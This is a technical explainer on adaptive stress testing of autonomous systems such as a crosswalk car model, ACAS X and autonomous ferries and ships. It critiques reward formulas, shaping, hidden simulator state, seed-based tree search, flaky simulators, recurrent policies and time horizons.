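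The crosswalk example rewards runs that end without a collision instead of penalizing them, because its values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are −100,000 and −10,000 and the formula subtracts them. A run that ended with the pedestrian 20 metres from the car would earn 300,000, while a collision would earn 0. The cart-pole values are positive and give the intended penalty.

Koren and Kochenderfer leave no doubt about the intention, since they write that unlikely actions have a higher cost. A consistent version keeps all the constants at 0 or above and writes the likelihood term as a logarithm:

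$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if a failure has occurred} \\ -\alpha - \beta d & \text{if the run ended without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) - \eta h(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 10$ and $\eta = 0$, this gives the last column of the table for the crossing.

The black-box reward of Vatle and colleagues contains a misprinted "or" that, taken literally, subtracts the miss distance at every ordinary step. This would change the search in another way. If the wrapper measures $d$ before each move at the crossing, two darts return −6 − 3 = −9 and three hesitations return −6 − 4 − 2 = −12, so the learner would look for the quickest collision regardless of its probability. The misprint is probably confined to the paper, because the gray-box formula correctly has "and" and, according to the text, both versions calculate the reward in the same way.

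### The last step's likelihood

A reward function with the right signs and constants can still leave out the log-likelihood of the final disturbance in a path. This happens if Step checks the state after the move, as in the wrapper for the crossing, and the reward function applies the three cases to the values returned by that call. The call that causes the collision returns "true" for the event flag, so its reward is $R_E$, with no log-likelihood term.

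With $R_E = 0$, the crossing's scores change as follows.

| Disturbances | Probability | Correct return | Return without the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hesitations | 7.29·10⁻⁴ | −7.22 | −4.82 |
| Two hesitations, then a dart | 8.1·10⁻⁵ | −9.42 | −4.82 |
| Two darts in a row | 1.0·10⁻⁴ | −9.21 | −4.61 |

Two darts now get a higher reward than three hesitations, although they are about seven times less likely. A dart at the end is also penalized no more than a hesitation there. With continuous disturbances, the learner could keep the pedestrian on a nearly normal course and then make her lunge at the car in the last step, however violently, without any penalty. The resulting collisions would look like genuine weaknesses of the car up to the final moment.

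Lee and colleagues avoid the error because their algorithm calls IsTerminal before Step, and their Step reports on the state before the move. For three hesitations, the sequence is:

1. IsTerminal returns "false" at a total of 0, and the first hesitation earns −2.41.
2. IsTerminal returns "false" at a total of 2, and the second hesitation earns −2.41.
3. IsTerminal returns "false" at a total of 4, and the third hesitation earns −2.41.
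4. IsTerminal returns "true" at a total of 6, Step reports the collision, and the reward is $R_E$.

The sum is −7.22, as it should be. This requires a fourth call to Step, which draws one more disturbance and advances a simulation that has already ended in a collision. The algorithm ignores that disturbance's likelihood, but the simulator has to be able to handle the call.

A Gymnasium environment can't easily follow this order, because its `step()` function returns the reward together with the flag that ends the run. A wrapper of that kind should add the final reward to the last log-likelihood:

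```
Reward(likelihood, event, miss_distance, at_horizon):
    reward = log(likelihood)
    if event:
        reward = reward + R_E
    else if at_horizon:
        reward = reward - alpha - beta * miss_distance
    return reward
```

*Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) gives both forms of the reward. It first lists the three cases, then rewrites them as a sum that always includes $\log p(x)$. It treats the two forms as equivalent, but if Step checks the new state, only the sum counts the final disturbance.

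The reward formula published by Sitorus and colleagues has separate cases and, taken literally, gives the decision that leads to a collision a reward of 0 instead of the usual penalty for an abrupt change of angle. The final turn before the collision is therefore not penalized, even though its penalty would often be the largest.

### Rewards only at the end

Some systems produce no useful output until a run is complete. The software in the flight-plan study is one of them, so Moss and colleagues used an *episodic reward*, giving 0 at every intermediate step and scoring the whole plan at the end.

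Delaying the likelihood terms doesn't by itself change which path is best. Three hesitations at the crossing could bring a reward of −2.41 each or a single reward of −7.22, for the same return. A tree search can compare its options in either case, because all the options at any point in the tree share the same past, and including the likelihood of that past adds the same amount to each option's score. But the delay hides which step lowered the return, so the learner has to work that out by comparing many complete runs.

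The flight-plan study also changed what it was searching for. Its final reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} (\log p - d)\, R_E & \text{if a failure has occurred} \\ \log p - d & \text{if not,} \end{cases}$$

with $R_E = 100$, where $p$ is the likelihood of the sampled flight plan. The failure is a disagreement of more than 10 feet between two calculations of the length of a turn. The miss distance is

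$$d = 100 \log \frac{10}{\text{largest disagreement in feet}},$$

which is negative for failures and falls further as they get worse. The reward therefore favours severe failures as well as likely ones. Doubling the disagreement in a failure lowers $d$ by 69 and so adds about 6,900 points to the reward, as much as making the flight plan about 10³⁰ times as likely.

Multiplying by 100 is meant to give failures a higher reward than other runs, but it does so only when $\log p - d$ is positive. For example, $\log p$ might be −150 for each of three flight plans.

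| Largest disagreement | $-d$ | Failure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 feet | −10.5 | No | −161 |
| 11 feet | 9.5 | Yes | −14,047 |
| 3 nautical miles | 751 | Yes | About 60,000 |

The failure by one foot scores far below the near miss. With this likelihood, the disagreement must exceed about 45 feet before the factor of 100 helps. The problem may have had little effect in the study, where the average miss distance over all AST search runs was about −920. The researchers warn that the reward may not suit other applications.

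Their software offers the same formula as an option. The package's ordinary reward adds a bonus, which defaults to 0 according to SISL. That default is harmless there, but in the episodic formula it would give every failure a score of 0, regardless of likelihood or severity. A tester who switches to episodic rewards should therefore check the bonus first.

### Guidance that leaves the best path unchanged

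A penalty at the end of a run gives the learner no immediate sign that a disturbance was useful. At the crossing, the first hesitation lowers the reward by 2.41 and brings the collision closer, but the reward doesn't reflect the smaller miss distance until the run ends.

*Potential-based shaping* adds guidance at every step. The tester chooses a *potential* $\phi(s)$, a number for how promising a state is, and adds

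$$F = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a term of this form doesn't change which policies are best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance (2026)* notes that this holds even if the potential is a poor guide, or changes during training.

In their 2021 work on vehicle risk, Moss and colleagues apply shaping to AST with $\phi(s) = -d(s)$ and $\gamma = 1$. The added term is then $d(s) - d(s')$, which is how much closer the vehicles got during the step. The wrapper already reports the miss distance, so this term needs no new access to the simulator. If the miss distance in the crossing example is multiplied by 10 throughout, the immediate reward for the first hesitation is −2.41 + 20 = 17.59, compared with −0.11 for a steady step.

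The guidance leaves the best path unchanged because most of it cancels. Without discounting, the terms along a run add up to

$$\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0),$$

since each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A pedestrian who steps towards the car and back again gains nothing overall. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning (2026)* points out that single steps around such a loop can still earn positive rewards, although the loop as a whole can't raise the score.

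The starting potential $\phi(s_0)$ is the same for every run from a given start, but the final potential $\phi(s_T)$ depends on what the learner did. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping (2024)* explains that maximising the shaped return is therefore a different problem from maximising the original return. The usual fix is to set the potential to 0 in every terminal state. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this includes the final state of runs stopped by a time limit. In AST, the fix therefore applies both when a run ends in a failure and when it reaches the horizon.

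The crossing shows the effect of this condition. The table uses the raw miss distance, the three-step horizon and $R_E = 0$.

| Disturbances | No shaping | Final potential 0 | Final potential $-d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steady steps | −6.32 | −0.32 | −6.32 |
| Two hesitations, one steady step | −6.92 | −0.92 | −2.92 |
| Three hesitations | −7.22 | −1.22 | −1.22 |

With a final potential of 0, every return rises by 6 and their order stays the same. The learner still prefers not to fail, because shaping that follows the rule can't make up for a gap that was already too small. Müller and Kudenko likewise conclude that, in tasks with a goal state, the original reward has to supply the incentive to end there. With a final potential of $-d$, three hesitations rank first. This happens to suit the tester, but it does so by penalizing the miss distance a second time.

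Moss and colleagues don't set the final potential to 0. For runs without a failure, this only widens the gap. For failures, it can change the ranking, because the distance is measured between the centres of the two road users and isn't 0 on impact. If the distances are in metres, a collision with the centres 2 metres apart scores 2 points more than an equally likely one with the centres 4 metres apart, which can outweigh a sevenfold difference in likelihood. Setting the potential to 0 at the end of every run would remove this bias.

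*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping (2023)* deliberately keeps the final potential, because setting it to 0 in a task that rewards only reaching the goal would give every run that misses the goal the same return. Keeping the potential makes a near miss score better than a distant one. AST can get the same benefit from the miss-distance penalty, which applies only to runs without a failure and so does not change how failures are ranked.

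Shaping can still fail to speed up the search. Müller and Kudenko tested it on a 25-by-25 grid, using the best possible potential. A learner that initially valued every move at 0 converged quickly, but learners that started from 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. They fix this by shifting the potential by a constant divided by $\gamma - 1$, but this is impossible in AST, where $\gamma$ is 1 and the divisor is therefore zero.

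Because AST has no discount, it does avoid another problem they describe, in which small steps in the wrong direction earn a positive reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a potential of minus the distance, a pedestrian 35 metres from the car could move 20 centimetres further away and earn a reward of 0.15.

Guidance that isn't a difference of potentials has no such guarantee. The tester can choose any term $\eta h(s)$ in the 2020 formula, and the ship study's bonus for steering towards an interception depends on the angle chosen at each decision. A run with more decisions can collect that bonus more often, so the highest-scoring collision may not have the smoothest courses. A tester can still use such terms to direct the search, then rank the failures it finds by their log-likelihoods alone.

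## What if the simulator hides its state?

ACAS X can order a climb of 2,500 feet per minute only if it has already ordered one of 1,500. Suppose two simulated encounters reach the same positions, speeds and headings, but the system has issued the weaker order in only one of them. It can issue the stronger order only in that encounter, so the two may end differently. The compiled binary stores the past orders, but no function returns them. The binary also stores a running estimate of the other aircraft's climb rate, which it calculates from past altitudes.

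For a learner that observes only positions, speeds and headings, the same disturbance in the same apparent situation would sometimes lead to a collision and sometimes not. The simulator's full state determines what can happen next, so the simulator still has the Markov property, but the learner's partial observations don't.

In the crossing example, the wrapper might hide the running total and return only the pedestrian's last move. A dart after a steady step causes a collision if the hidden total is 3 or more, but not otherwise. A learner that stores a single value for "dart after a steady step" averages over these two cases, so its estimate is wrong for both.

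Textbooks call a decision problem with hidden state a *partially observable Markov decision process*. The general solution is to base each choice on the whole history of observations and actions, or on a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to every state the simulator could be in. AST usually needs less information than this because the search controls all the randomness.

### A failure is a list of disturbances

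In a deterministic simulator with a fixed start, the state after $t$ steps depends only on the disturbances so far:

$$s_t = F(s_0, x_0, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

A failure is therefore just a list of disturbances, so hiding the state doesn't make any failure impossible to find. Anyone who has the list can reproduce the collision without reading the state, and a tester could in principle find the list by trying lists at random.

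Hiding the state slows learning. After ten steps at the crossing, 156 different histories can still be running, but they share only five totals (0, 2, 3, 4 and 5). A learner that reads the total can apply what it learned after "hesitates, darts" to every other history with a total of 5. A learner that sees only its own past choices has to treat all 156 histories as separate cases or learn which ones are alike.

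A list also works poorly from new starting points. If the total starts at 2, two hesitations cause a collision. If it starts at 0, the same list raises it only to 4, which is a near miss. A learner that could see the total would make the pedestrian hesitate again.

### Seeds in place of disturbances

Lee and colleagues call a simulator a *seed-action simulator* if it hides its state and accepts only a seed at each step. A seed produces the same disturbance whenever it follows the same earlier seeds, so the list of seeds used so far identifies the simulator's state. The search returns to that state by calling Initialize and replaying the list.

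Seeds chosen at random produce disturbances at the frequencies in the disturbance model. Of every 100 seeds, about 90 make the pedestrian keep pace, nine make her hesitate and one makes her dart. The search can't select a dart directly, so it has to try seeds until one produces a dart, and then reuse that seed at the same point.

One list of seeds can also drive two simulators. Lee and colleagues do this in *differential* stress testing, which looks for encounters where ACAS X fails and its predecessor doesn't. They run two copies of the simulator that differ only in the system under test, and give both the same seed at every step. The pilots fly identically in both copies until the two systems give different instructions. The reward rises as the aircraft get closer together with ACAS X and as they stay further apart with the older system. The pair has the same three functions as a single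 seed-action simulator, so the search algorithm needs no changes.

### Tree search over seeds

The algorithm is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices and mostly explores the branches that have given the best results so far. Each node is a list of seeds, and the root is the empty list. For each node, the search records the number of visits $N$ and the seeds it has tried there. For each of those seeds, it records the number of uses $n$ and the average return $Q$ that followed.

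One iteration is one complete run:

1. The search calls Initialize and starts from the root.
2. If the node has fewer than $kN^{\alpha}$ seeds, the search draws a new one at random. Otherwise it picks the known seed with the highest value of $Q + c\sqrt{\log N / n}$.
3. It calls Step with that seed, calculates the reward and adds the seed to the list.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the list is one that the tree doesn't contain. It then adds the list as a new node and completes the run with random seeds. This last part is the *rollout*.
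5. It works back along the nodes it passed through and updates each average with the return from that point on.
6. If the whole run scored higher than any before it, the search stores the run's complete list of seeds.

The limit in step 2 is called *progressive widening*. There are so many possible seeds that, without a limit, the search could try a new one on every visit, and each average would come from a single run. The limit makes the search return to seeds it has already tried, while still allowing new ones as the number of visits grows.

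The constant $c$ sets how much the search favours seeds it has seldom tried. Lee and colleagues set it to 100, so after 2,000 visits to a node, a seed used once gets a bonus of about 276 points and a seed used 100 times gets about 28. These bonuses are large compared with differences in log-likelihood, but the returns in the aircraft study also include a miss distance, which can be hundreds or thousands of feet.

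The search doesn't need functions for saving and restoring state because it never has to start in the middle of a run. Each iteration starts from the beginning and passes through the earlier states to reach later ones.

The search needs to store its best run because the tree does not hold the seeds from rollouts. The best path will often include a rollout, so the search would otherwise lose part of it. Averaging can also hide a good find. If a seed leads to one likely collision and fifty uneventful runs, its average looks ordinary. The search will still report that collision, but it may not go back to look for a more likely one nearby.

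### Disturbances too rare to draw

For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues used $k = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.85$ and 2,000 iterations. By the end of the search, the number of seeds tried at the root is about

$$0.5 \times 2000^{0.85} \approx 320.$$

Suppose the likeliest failure has to begin with a disturbance that has a probability of 0.001, such as a normally distributed acceleration more than 3.1 standard deviations above its mean. The chance that at least one of the 320 seeds produces it is

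$$1 - 0.999^{320} \approx 0.27.$$

In nearly three out of four searches, then, the disturbance never occurs at the first step, and choosing well among the other seeds can't make up for that. Raising the chance that it occurs there to 95% would require about 3,000 seeds at the root, which takes about 28,000 iterations.

The problem is worse deeper in the tree. The 2,000 visits average about six per seed at the root, and a node with six visits may hold only three seeds. Even a favoured branch with 500 visits would hold only about 98 seeds, with about a 9% chance that the rare disturbance is among them. The search draws up to 100,000 seeds in total, so the disturbance should occur about 100 times, but most of those draws happen during rollouts, at steps where it may not help.

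Lee and colleagues note that this kind of tree search converges to the best solution as the number of iterations grows. The calculation shows that this guarantee helps little at 2,000 iterations if the failure needs a rare disturbance at a particular moment. The method is much better suited to failures that build up from several moderately unlikely disturbances.

If the tester can change the code that draws the disturbances, Step can draw from a wider distribution, in which extreme values are more common, and still return each disturbance's likelihood under the original model. The search then finds rare disturbances sooner, and the reward still penalises them correctly.

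### Runs that don't repeat

Replay works only if every random process in the simulator takes its numbers from the seeded generator and everything else is deterministic. If each step reproduces with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a 50-step path reproduces with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61. At 0.999 per step, the probability is 0.95. When replay is unreliable, a node deep in the tree covers several states, and its average return mixes the returns from all of them.

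The seed may not control all of the randomness. The system under test may contain its own randomised search, or a library may seed itself from the clock. State left over from an earlier run is harder to spot. In C++, for example, the standard object for drawing normally distributed numbers can generate two values at a time and keep the second for the next call. Reseeding the generator doesn't clear the stored value, so the first disturbance of a run can depend on the previous run. To check for this, a tester can run list A, then list B, then list A again, and compare the two runs of A.

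Timing can also make identical runs differ. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 30 runs of one driving simulation with identical parameters. Switching off the sensor noise cut the standard deviation of the results by a factor of 2.8, so about a third of the spread remained. The simulator's components run as separate programs that don't wait for one another, so small changes in computing time alter which data each one has when it acts. The motion controller also uses an optimiser that is not deterministic.

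*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* points out that physics calculations and image rendering can also vary. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) report that a fixed traffic seed does not reproduce a run in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They therefore treat each run as a separate random draw, even when the seed is the same.

If two runs diverge only after a collision, an AST search that ends each run at the first collision records the same failure in both. Divergence on contact does matter if the target failure is a second collision or an injury, or if the system under test is a robot whose task requires touching things.

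In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied contact in seven robot simulators that run many copies of a scene at once on a graphics processor. They simulated a steel ball rolling down a slope into a stack of 27 cubes and recorded where the cubes ended up. The results varied significantly between runs, and between copies within a run, although every copy started identically. They attribute this variation to the processor running calculations in parallel. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and a collision magnifies the difference. A tester who finds a failure in one copy and replays it in another can therefore fail to reproduce it, even without having changed anything.

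How common the problem is depends on the simulator and on what counts as a difference. In 2025, Osikowicz and colleagues found that one-third of their CARLA driving scenarios were potentially *flaky*, meaning that repeated runs can give different results, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). They traced this to bugs and the rendering engine, among other causes. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reported that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and excluded them from its dataset. AST can't exclude such tests in advance because it creates its runs during the search.

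Perfect repetition may not be necessary. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) also found significant variation in CARLA. It proposes repeating a run, measuring the largest deviation in any road user's path at any moment, and restricting the simulation until that deviation is tolerable. In a stress test, the tolerable deviation depends on the failure. If the car overlaps the pedestrian by half a metre, a deviation of 5 centimetres will not prevent the collision, but it might if the overlap is only 2 centimetres. Testers should also save the full record of a failing run when it first happens, so that they can still study it if the replay differs.

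### Seeds against direct control on the ferry

In their ferry study, Vatle and colleagues directly compared searching by seeds with searching by disturbances. In the gray-box version, the learner chose the other vessel's speed and heading and the noise in the ferry's tracking system, and it received the vessels' positions and headings after each step. In the black-box version, it chose only a seed and received no state. They ran 50,000 episodes of each version in a scenario with one fast-moving vessel.

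| Version | Failures | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box (seeds) | 4,035 | 8.1% |
| Gray-box (disturbances) | 4,493 | 9.0% |

Direct control produced 11% more failures than seeds did, but Vatle and colleagues regard the results as quite similar. They recommend seeds when the simulator is complicated or the tester knows little about ships, and suggest direct control when the simulator exposes its state and the tester understands it.

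This is reasonable practical advice, but the comparison is weaker than 100,000 episodes make it look. The episodes are not independent, because each search learns as it goes, and one early discovery can affect thousands of later episodes. The gap of 458 failures would be about five standard errors if the episodes were independent, far too large for chance. But the relevant sample size is the number of separate searches, and the paper reports one of each kind. It also doesn't report how many failures purely random disturbances would have caused, so it isn't clear how much either search had learned.

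Only the gray-box learner had both direct control and a view of the state, so the result can't separate their effects. The type of simulation also determines which search algorithms are available in AdaStress, the package the study used.

The scenario also favoured seeds. Vatle and colleagues chose the spread of the speeds and headings so that even the most extreme values would occur with some frequency. Random seeds therefore produce sharp turns fairly often, and the difficulty with rare disturbances hardly arises. The gap could be much wider if dangerous manoeuvres were as rare in the disturbance model as they are at sea.

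### A network that remembers

A tree search over seeds must start over whenever the initial state changes. A neural network can apply what it learned from one initial state to another, but an ordinary network bases each choice only on its current input, which is not enough if the state is hidden. A *recurrent* network also has a memory, a set of numbers that it updates at every step and uses in its next choice. The usual type is the long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which learns what to store and what to discard.

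Koren and Kochenderfer introduced this approach to AST in their crosswalk study. At each step, their network receives its own previous disturbance and, in one version, the starting state. It gets no information about the car, so it relies on the simulation being deterministic.

They divided the range of starting states into 32 regions and tested each method at the centre of every region. All the methods except the last in the table trained separately for each start.

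| Method | Access to the state | Starts with a collision | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | None | 21 of 32 | −145.8 |
| Network without memory | Full | 29 of 32 | −139.4 |
| Recurrent network | None | 30 of 32 | −125.5 |
| One recurrent network for all starts | Starting state only | 25 of 32 | −98.9 |

The recurrent network did about as well without seeing the simulator's state as the ordinary network did with it. This is decent evidence that a learner in a deterministic simulator can use a memory of its own choices in place of the state.

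The single network for all starts found the most likely collision, but it found collisions from 25 of the 32 starts, while the networks trained on one start each found them from 30. Koren and Kochenderfer also report that the single network found a collision in all 32 regions, but for that count they sampled starting states throughout each region and kept the best result. The other methods had only the centre point of each region, so 25 is the fairer figure to compare with theirs.

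### The 2026 ship study

In their 2026 ship study, Sitorus and colleagues test recurrent policies on a much larger simulator. They chose a policy over a tree search because they wanted a reusable generator that could take a new traffic situation and steer the other ships towards a collision without searching again.

The collision avoidance system they tested is deliberately simple. It predicts how close each of the other two ships will come, picks the one that poses the greater risk, cuts the throttle to half and turns to starboard by a fixed angle. It can respond to only one ship at a time. The researchers knew about this weakness beforehand, so the experiment shows only whether a learner can exploit a known flaw.

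They compared three learning algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) improves a policy in small steps and here uses a network without memory. Recurrent PPO adds memory to PPO with an LSTM network. Soft actor-critic, also without memory here, reuses data from old runs and adds a bonus for varied choices. Each training run covered 10 million decisions in 64 parallel simulations, and most took five to eight days. The score is the percentage of 100 traffic situations in which the trained policy causes a collision with the ship under test.

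The researchers trained each algorithm five times with the same settings.

| Training run | Recurrent PPO | PPO | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 58 | 54 |
| 2 | 64 | 68 | 57 |
| 3 | 65 | 66 | 51 |
| 4 | 68 | 63 | 43 |
| 5 | 69 | 71 | 54 |
| Mean | 66.8 | 65.2 | 51.8 |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

Sitorus and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that memory appears particularly beneficial when a simulator offers limited observations. The recurrent policy's average lead over plain PPO is 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.4. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4.5 points worse to 7.7 points better. Plain PPO also had the best single run. The recurrent policy led by ten points in the first run of each, which shows how misleading one training run can be.

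The recurrent scores vary less than the PPO scores, and steadiness would be useful when a run takes most of a week. But with five runs each, the difference could be chance. The variance of the PPO scores is about 5.2 times as large, and the ratio would have to be about 9.6 to be significant at the 5% level in a standard test.

Soft actor-critic is clearly behind, by 13 points or more. This is a difference between learning algorithms and isn't evidence about memory, because plain PPO has no memory either.

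One explanation for the small effect is that the simulator hides little that matters. The avoidance system bases its decisions on the ships' positions and velocities, and the learner can read the positions, headings and forward speeds. Memory could still help, because the reward depends on the previous turning angle and on how many waypoints each ship has used, and the observations include neither. A better experiment would withhold more of the state, such as the speeds, and check whether the policy without memory does worse than the one with it.

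The scores are also weak evidence of how a policy would perform in new traffic. The 100 situations used for scoring are the same 100 used for training, so a policy could do well by learning them individually. A policy can't reach 100% because, according to the researchers, the other ships can't intercept the ship under test in at least two of the situations.

Sitorus and colleagues made a small change to the system under test, so that the ship turned to port instead of starboard, and ran the trained recurrent policy again. Its score fell from 68% to 19%. They then trained the policy for another 10 million decisions, choosing one of the two versions of the system at random for each run, and it reached 55% on each.

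A company might well use a trained policy to compare two releases of its software. Here, it would have concluded that turning to port prevents most of the collisions. Retraining the policy showed that the port-turning ship is far more vulnerable than the low score suggested. The score was low mostly because the policy had been trained against a different opponent. A fair comparison needs a fresh search, or at least retraining, for each version. Even then, the gap between 68% and 55% is hard to interpret, because the researchers did not train a policy on the port-turning version alone.

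Memory also had its most obvious use in this experiment. With two versions in use, the learner can't know which way the ship will turn until it sees the first avoidance manoeuvre, and a recurrent policy could remember that direction for the rest of the run. The researchers retrained only the recurrent policy, so we don't know whether plain PPO would have done worse.

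## What does the time limit put out of reach?

A search can find only failures that happen before the horizon. At the crossing, a horizon that is slightly too short also changes which failure the search reports.

| Horizon (steps) | Most likely failure path | Its probability | Probability of any collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – | 0 |
| 2 | Two darts | 1.0·10⁻⁴ | 1.0·10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | Three hesitations | 7.29·10⁻⁴ | 1.27·10⁻³ |
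| 10 | Three hesitations | 7.29·10⁻⁴ | 0.072 |
| 50 | Three hesitations | 7.29·10⁻⁴ | 0.89 |

With a limit of one step, the running total can't exceed 3, so no collision is possible. With two steps, a hesitation and a dart total only 5, so the only way to fail is two darts. A tester who stopped there would conclude that the car hits only pedestrians who run at it, and might reasonably take no action. A third step allows a failure that is seven times as likely and involves no running.

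After three steps the most likely path stays the same, although the total probability of a collision keeps rising. For discrete disturbances, a tester can even work out when a longer horizon stops being useful. No step at the crossing has a probability above 0.90, so a path of $n$ steps can't be likelier than $0.9^n$. Once the search has found three hesitations, a longer path can beat them only if

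$$n < \frac{\log(7.29 \times 10^{-4})}{\log 0.9} \approx 68.6.$$

A horizon of 68 steps is therefore enough here, whatever the car does. The bound doesn't hold for probability densities, which can exceed 1, or for likelihoods measured relative to the peak, which waiting doesn't lower.

### Horizons in the aircraft and ship studies

Lee and colleagues stopped their aircraft searches after 50 one-second steps. The 11 near mid-air collisions they illustrate happen between 36 and 50 seconds into the encounter. In the encounters with three aircraft, they set the starting distances so that the aircraft would meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened. The search therefore covers only roughly ten seconds after the first meeting.

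In the failure at 50 seconds, which occurred with ACAS X's predecessor on board, two aircraft cross safely, keep turning and meet again. A horizon one second shorter would have excluded it. Failures of this kind are the most likely to be cut off because they develop in stages, and a search that ends at 50 seconds cannot show how many happen at 55 or 70. When failures cluster near the horizon, the tester should repeat the search with a longer horizon.

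The 2026 ship study limits the number of choices instead of the time. After a ship has used its five waypoints, it sails on to its destination while the simulation continues. A collision can happen well after the learner's last decision, but the learner cannot produce one that needs a sixth turn from the same ship. Sitorus and colleagues also limit each turn to 30 degrees to keep the ships moving forward, so a ship that misses cannot easily come back for a second attempt.

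### Failures to make progress

Some failures don't happen at any particular moment. Vatle and colleagues give the example of a stationary object on the ferry's route. The ferry can't steer around it, so it stops to avoid a collision and may then wait forever. They acknowledge that their formulation would not find such a *deadlock*, because their event indicator detects only collisions.

A tester who wants to find deadlocks has to set a deadline and define failure as "the ferry has not arrived after so many seconds". The time limit is then part of the definition of failure, and the goal of the search is to reach it.

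The ferry study's time limits, 100 seconds in some scenarios and 150 in others, are too short to count failing to arrive by the end of the run as a failure. The ferry's goal is 190 metres from its start, and its top speed is 1.2 metres per second, so the crossing takes at least 158 seconds. Every run would count as a failure, even on an empty canal. A deadline of 300 seconds would allow for some sensible waiting.

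The wrapper's other outputs need to change too. The distance left to the goal doesn't work as a miss distance, because every run without a failure ends at the goal and scores 0. The time to spare on arrival works better, since a ferry that arrives two seconds before the deadline came close to failing. Likelihoods are also a problem, because a deadlock has to last until the deadline and the likelihood of a run falls with each step. If the most likely disturbance has a probability of 0.9 at each step, a run where it occurs at all 300 steps has a probability of about 2·10⁻¹⁴. A search for both collisions and deadlocks would then rank nearly every collision above the deadlocks, unless it measured the likelihood of each disturbance relative to that of the most likely one.

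A tester can instead define the failure as a lack of progress for a set period, so that the horizon only has to be longer than that period. The ship study similarly counts a prolonged departure from the planned route as a failure. However, the wrapper then has to run a timer, which becomes part of the state. The ship study's learner can observe how far the ship is from its route but not how long it has been off it.

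Neither definition separates a fault in the ferry's software from a route that is really blocked. A learner that steers the other vessels could park one in front of the ferry. To find software faults, the tester would have to count only the time the ferry spends waiting after the way is clear.

### The learner needs a clock

The best disturbance can depend on how much time is left. This table gives the best next move at the crossing for two values of the running total, with an end-of-run penalty of ten times the miss distance.

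| Steps left | Best move at a total of 0 | Return | Best move at a total of 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dart | −34.6 | Dart | −14.6 |
| 2 | Dart | −9.2 | Hesitate | −4.8 |
| 3 | Hesitate | −7.2 | Hesitate | −4.8 |

With one step left, neither pedestrian can cause a collision, and the dart only reduces the penalty. A learner that sees the total but not the number of steps left must use one value and one move for each total, although the right ones differ from row to row. For this learner, the problem no longer has the Markov property. The table also shows that some violent failures come from the time limit, because the learner does best with darts when time is short but would have chosen hesitations with more time.

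*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a minimal example of the same problem. An agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, but after jumping it loses 1 at every remaining step. The best plan is to wait and jump at the last moment, which an agent without a clock can't learn.

They also trained PPO, the algorithm later used in the ship study, on 19 simulated control tasks, with and without the remaining time as an input. Including the remaining time improved both performance and stability. The difference was greatest when they did not discount later rewards, where PPO without this input often diverged. AST normally doesn't discount later rewards either, so it falls into the case where the input made the most difference.

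The learner can account for the time limit if its observation includes the fraction of the horizon that remains. If the horizon is fixed, the number of steps so far works equally well. A tree search over lists of seeds already has this information, because the length of the list is the step number. A recurrent network can learn to count steps, and Koren and Kochenderfer chose one partly because similar states can have different values when the search reaches them at different times.

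Some studies don't give the learner the time. In the ferry study, the gray-box learner received positions and headings but not the time. In the ship study, the observations include neither the time nor the number of waypoints left, and the learner does not discount future rewards. Plain PPO still caused collisions in at least 58 of the 100 traffic situations in every training run. This may be because the position of the ship under test shows how much of its voyage is over. Pardo and colleagues note that observations correlated with time can partly make up for the missing time.

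They also point out that when the start is fixed and nothing is random, the best policy can depend on time alone. This is usually the case in AST, where a failure path is a list of disturbances and the step number determines which one comes next.

### Terminated or truncated?

Many reinforcement learners use *bootstrapping*. They estimate the return from a state by adding the reward they have just received to their current estimate for the next state. When a run ends, they need to know whether to include that second part. Gymnasium reports two separate flags for this purpose. The correct target, according to the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a page from the organisation that maintains Gymnasium, is

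$$y = r + \gamma\,(1 - \text{terminated})\,\hat{v}(s'),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\hat{v}(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state.

A run has *terminated* if the task is over and no more reward can follow. It is *truncated* if something outside the task cut it short, and then the learner should include its estimate of the reward that would have followed. Most time limits in reinforcement learning truncate runs, since they exist only to stop an agent from continuing forever.

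The horizon in AST is inherent to the task. When a run reaches it, the learner receives the miss-distance penalty, and Lee and colleagues specify that no reward comes afterwards. According to an older edition of the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, written for Gymnasium's predecessor, a time limit of this kind counts as termination, and the observation must include the remaining time.

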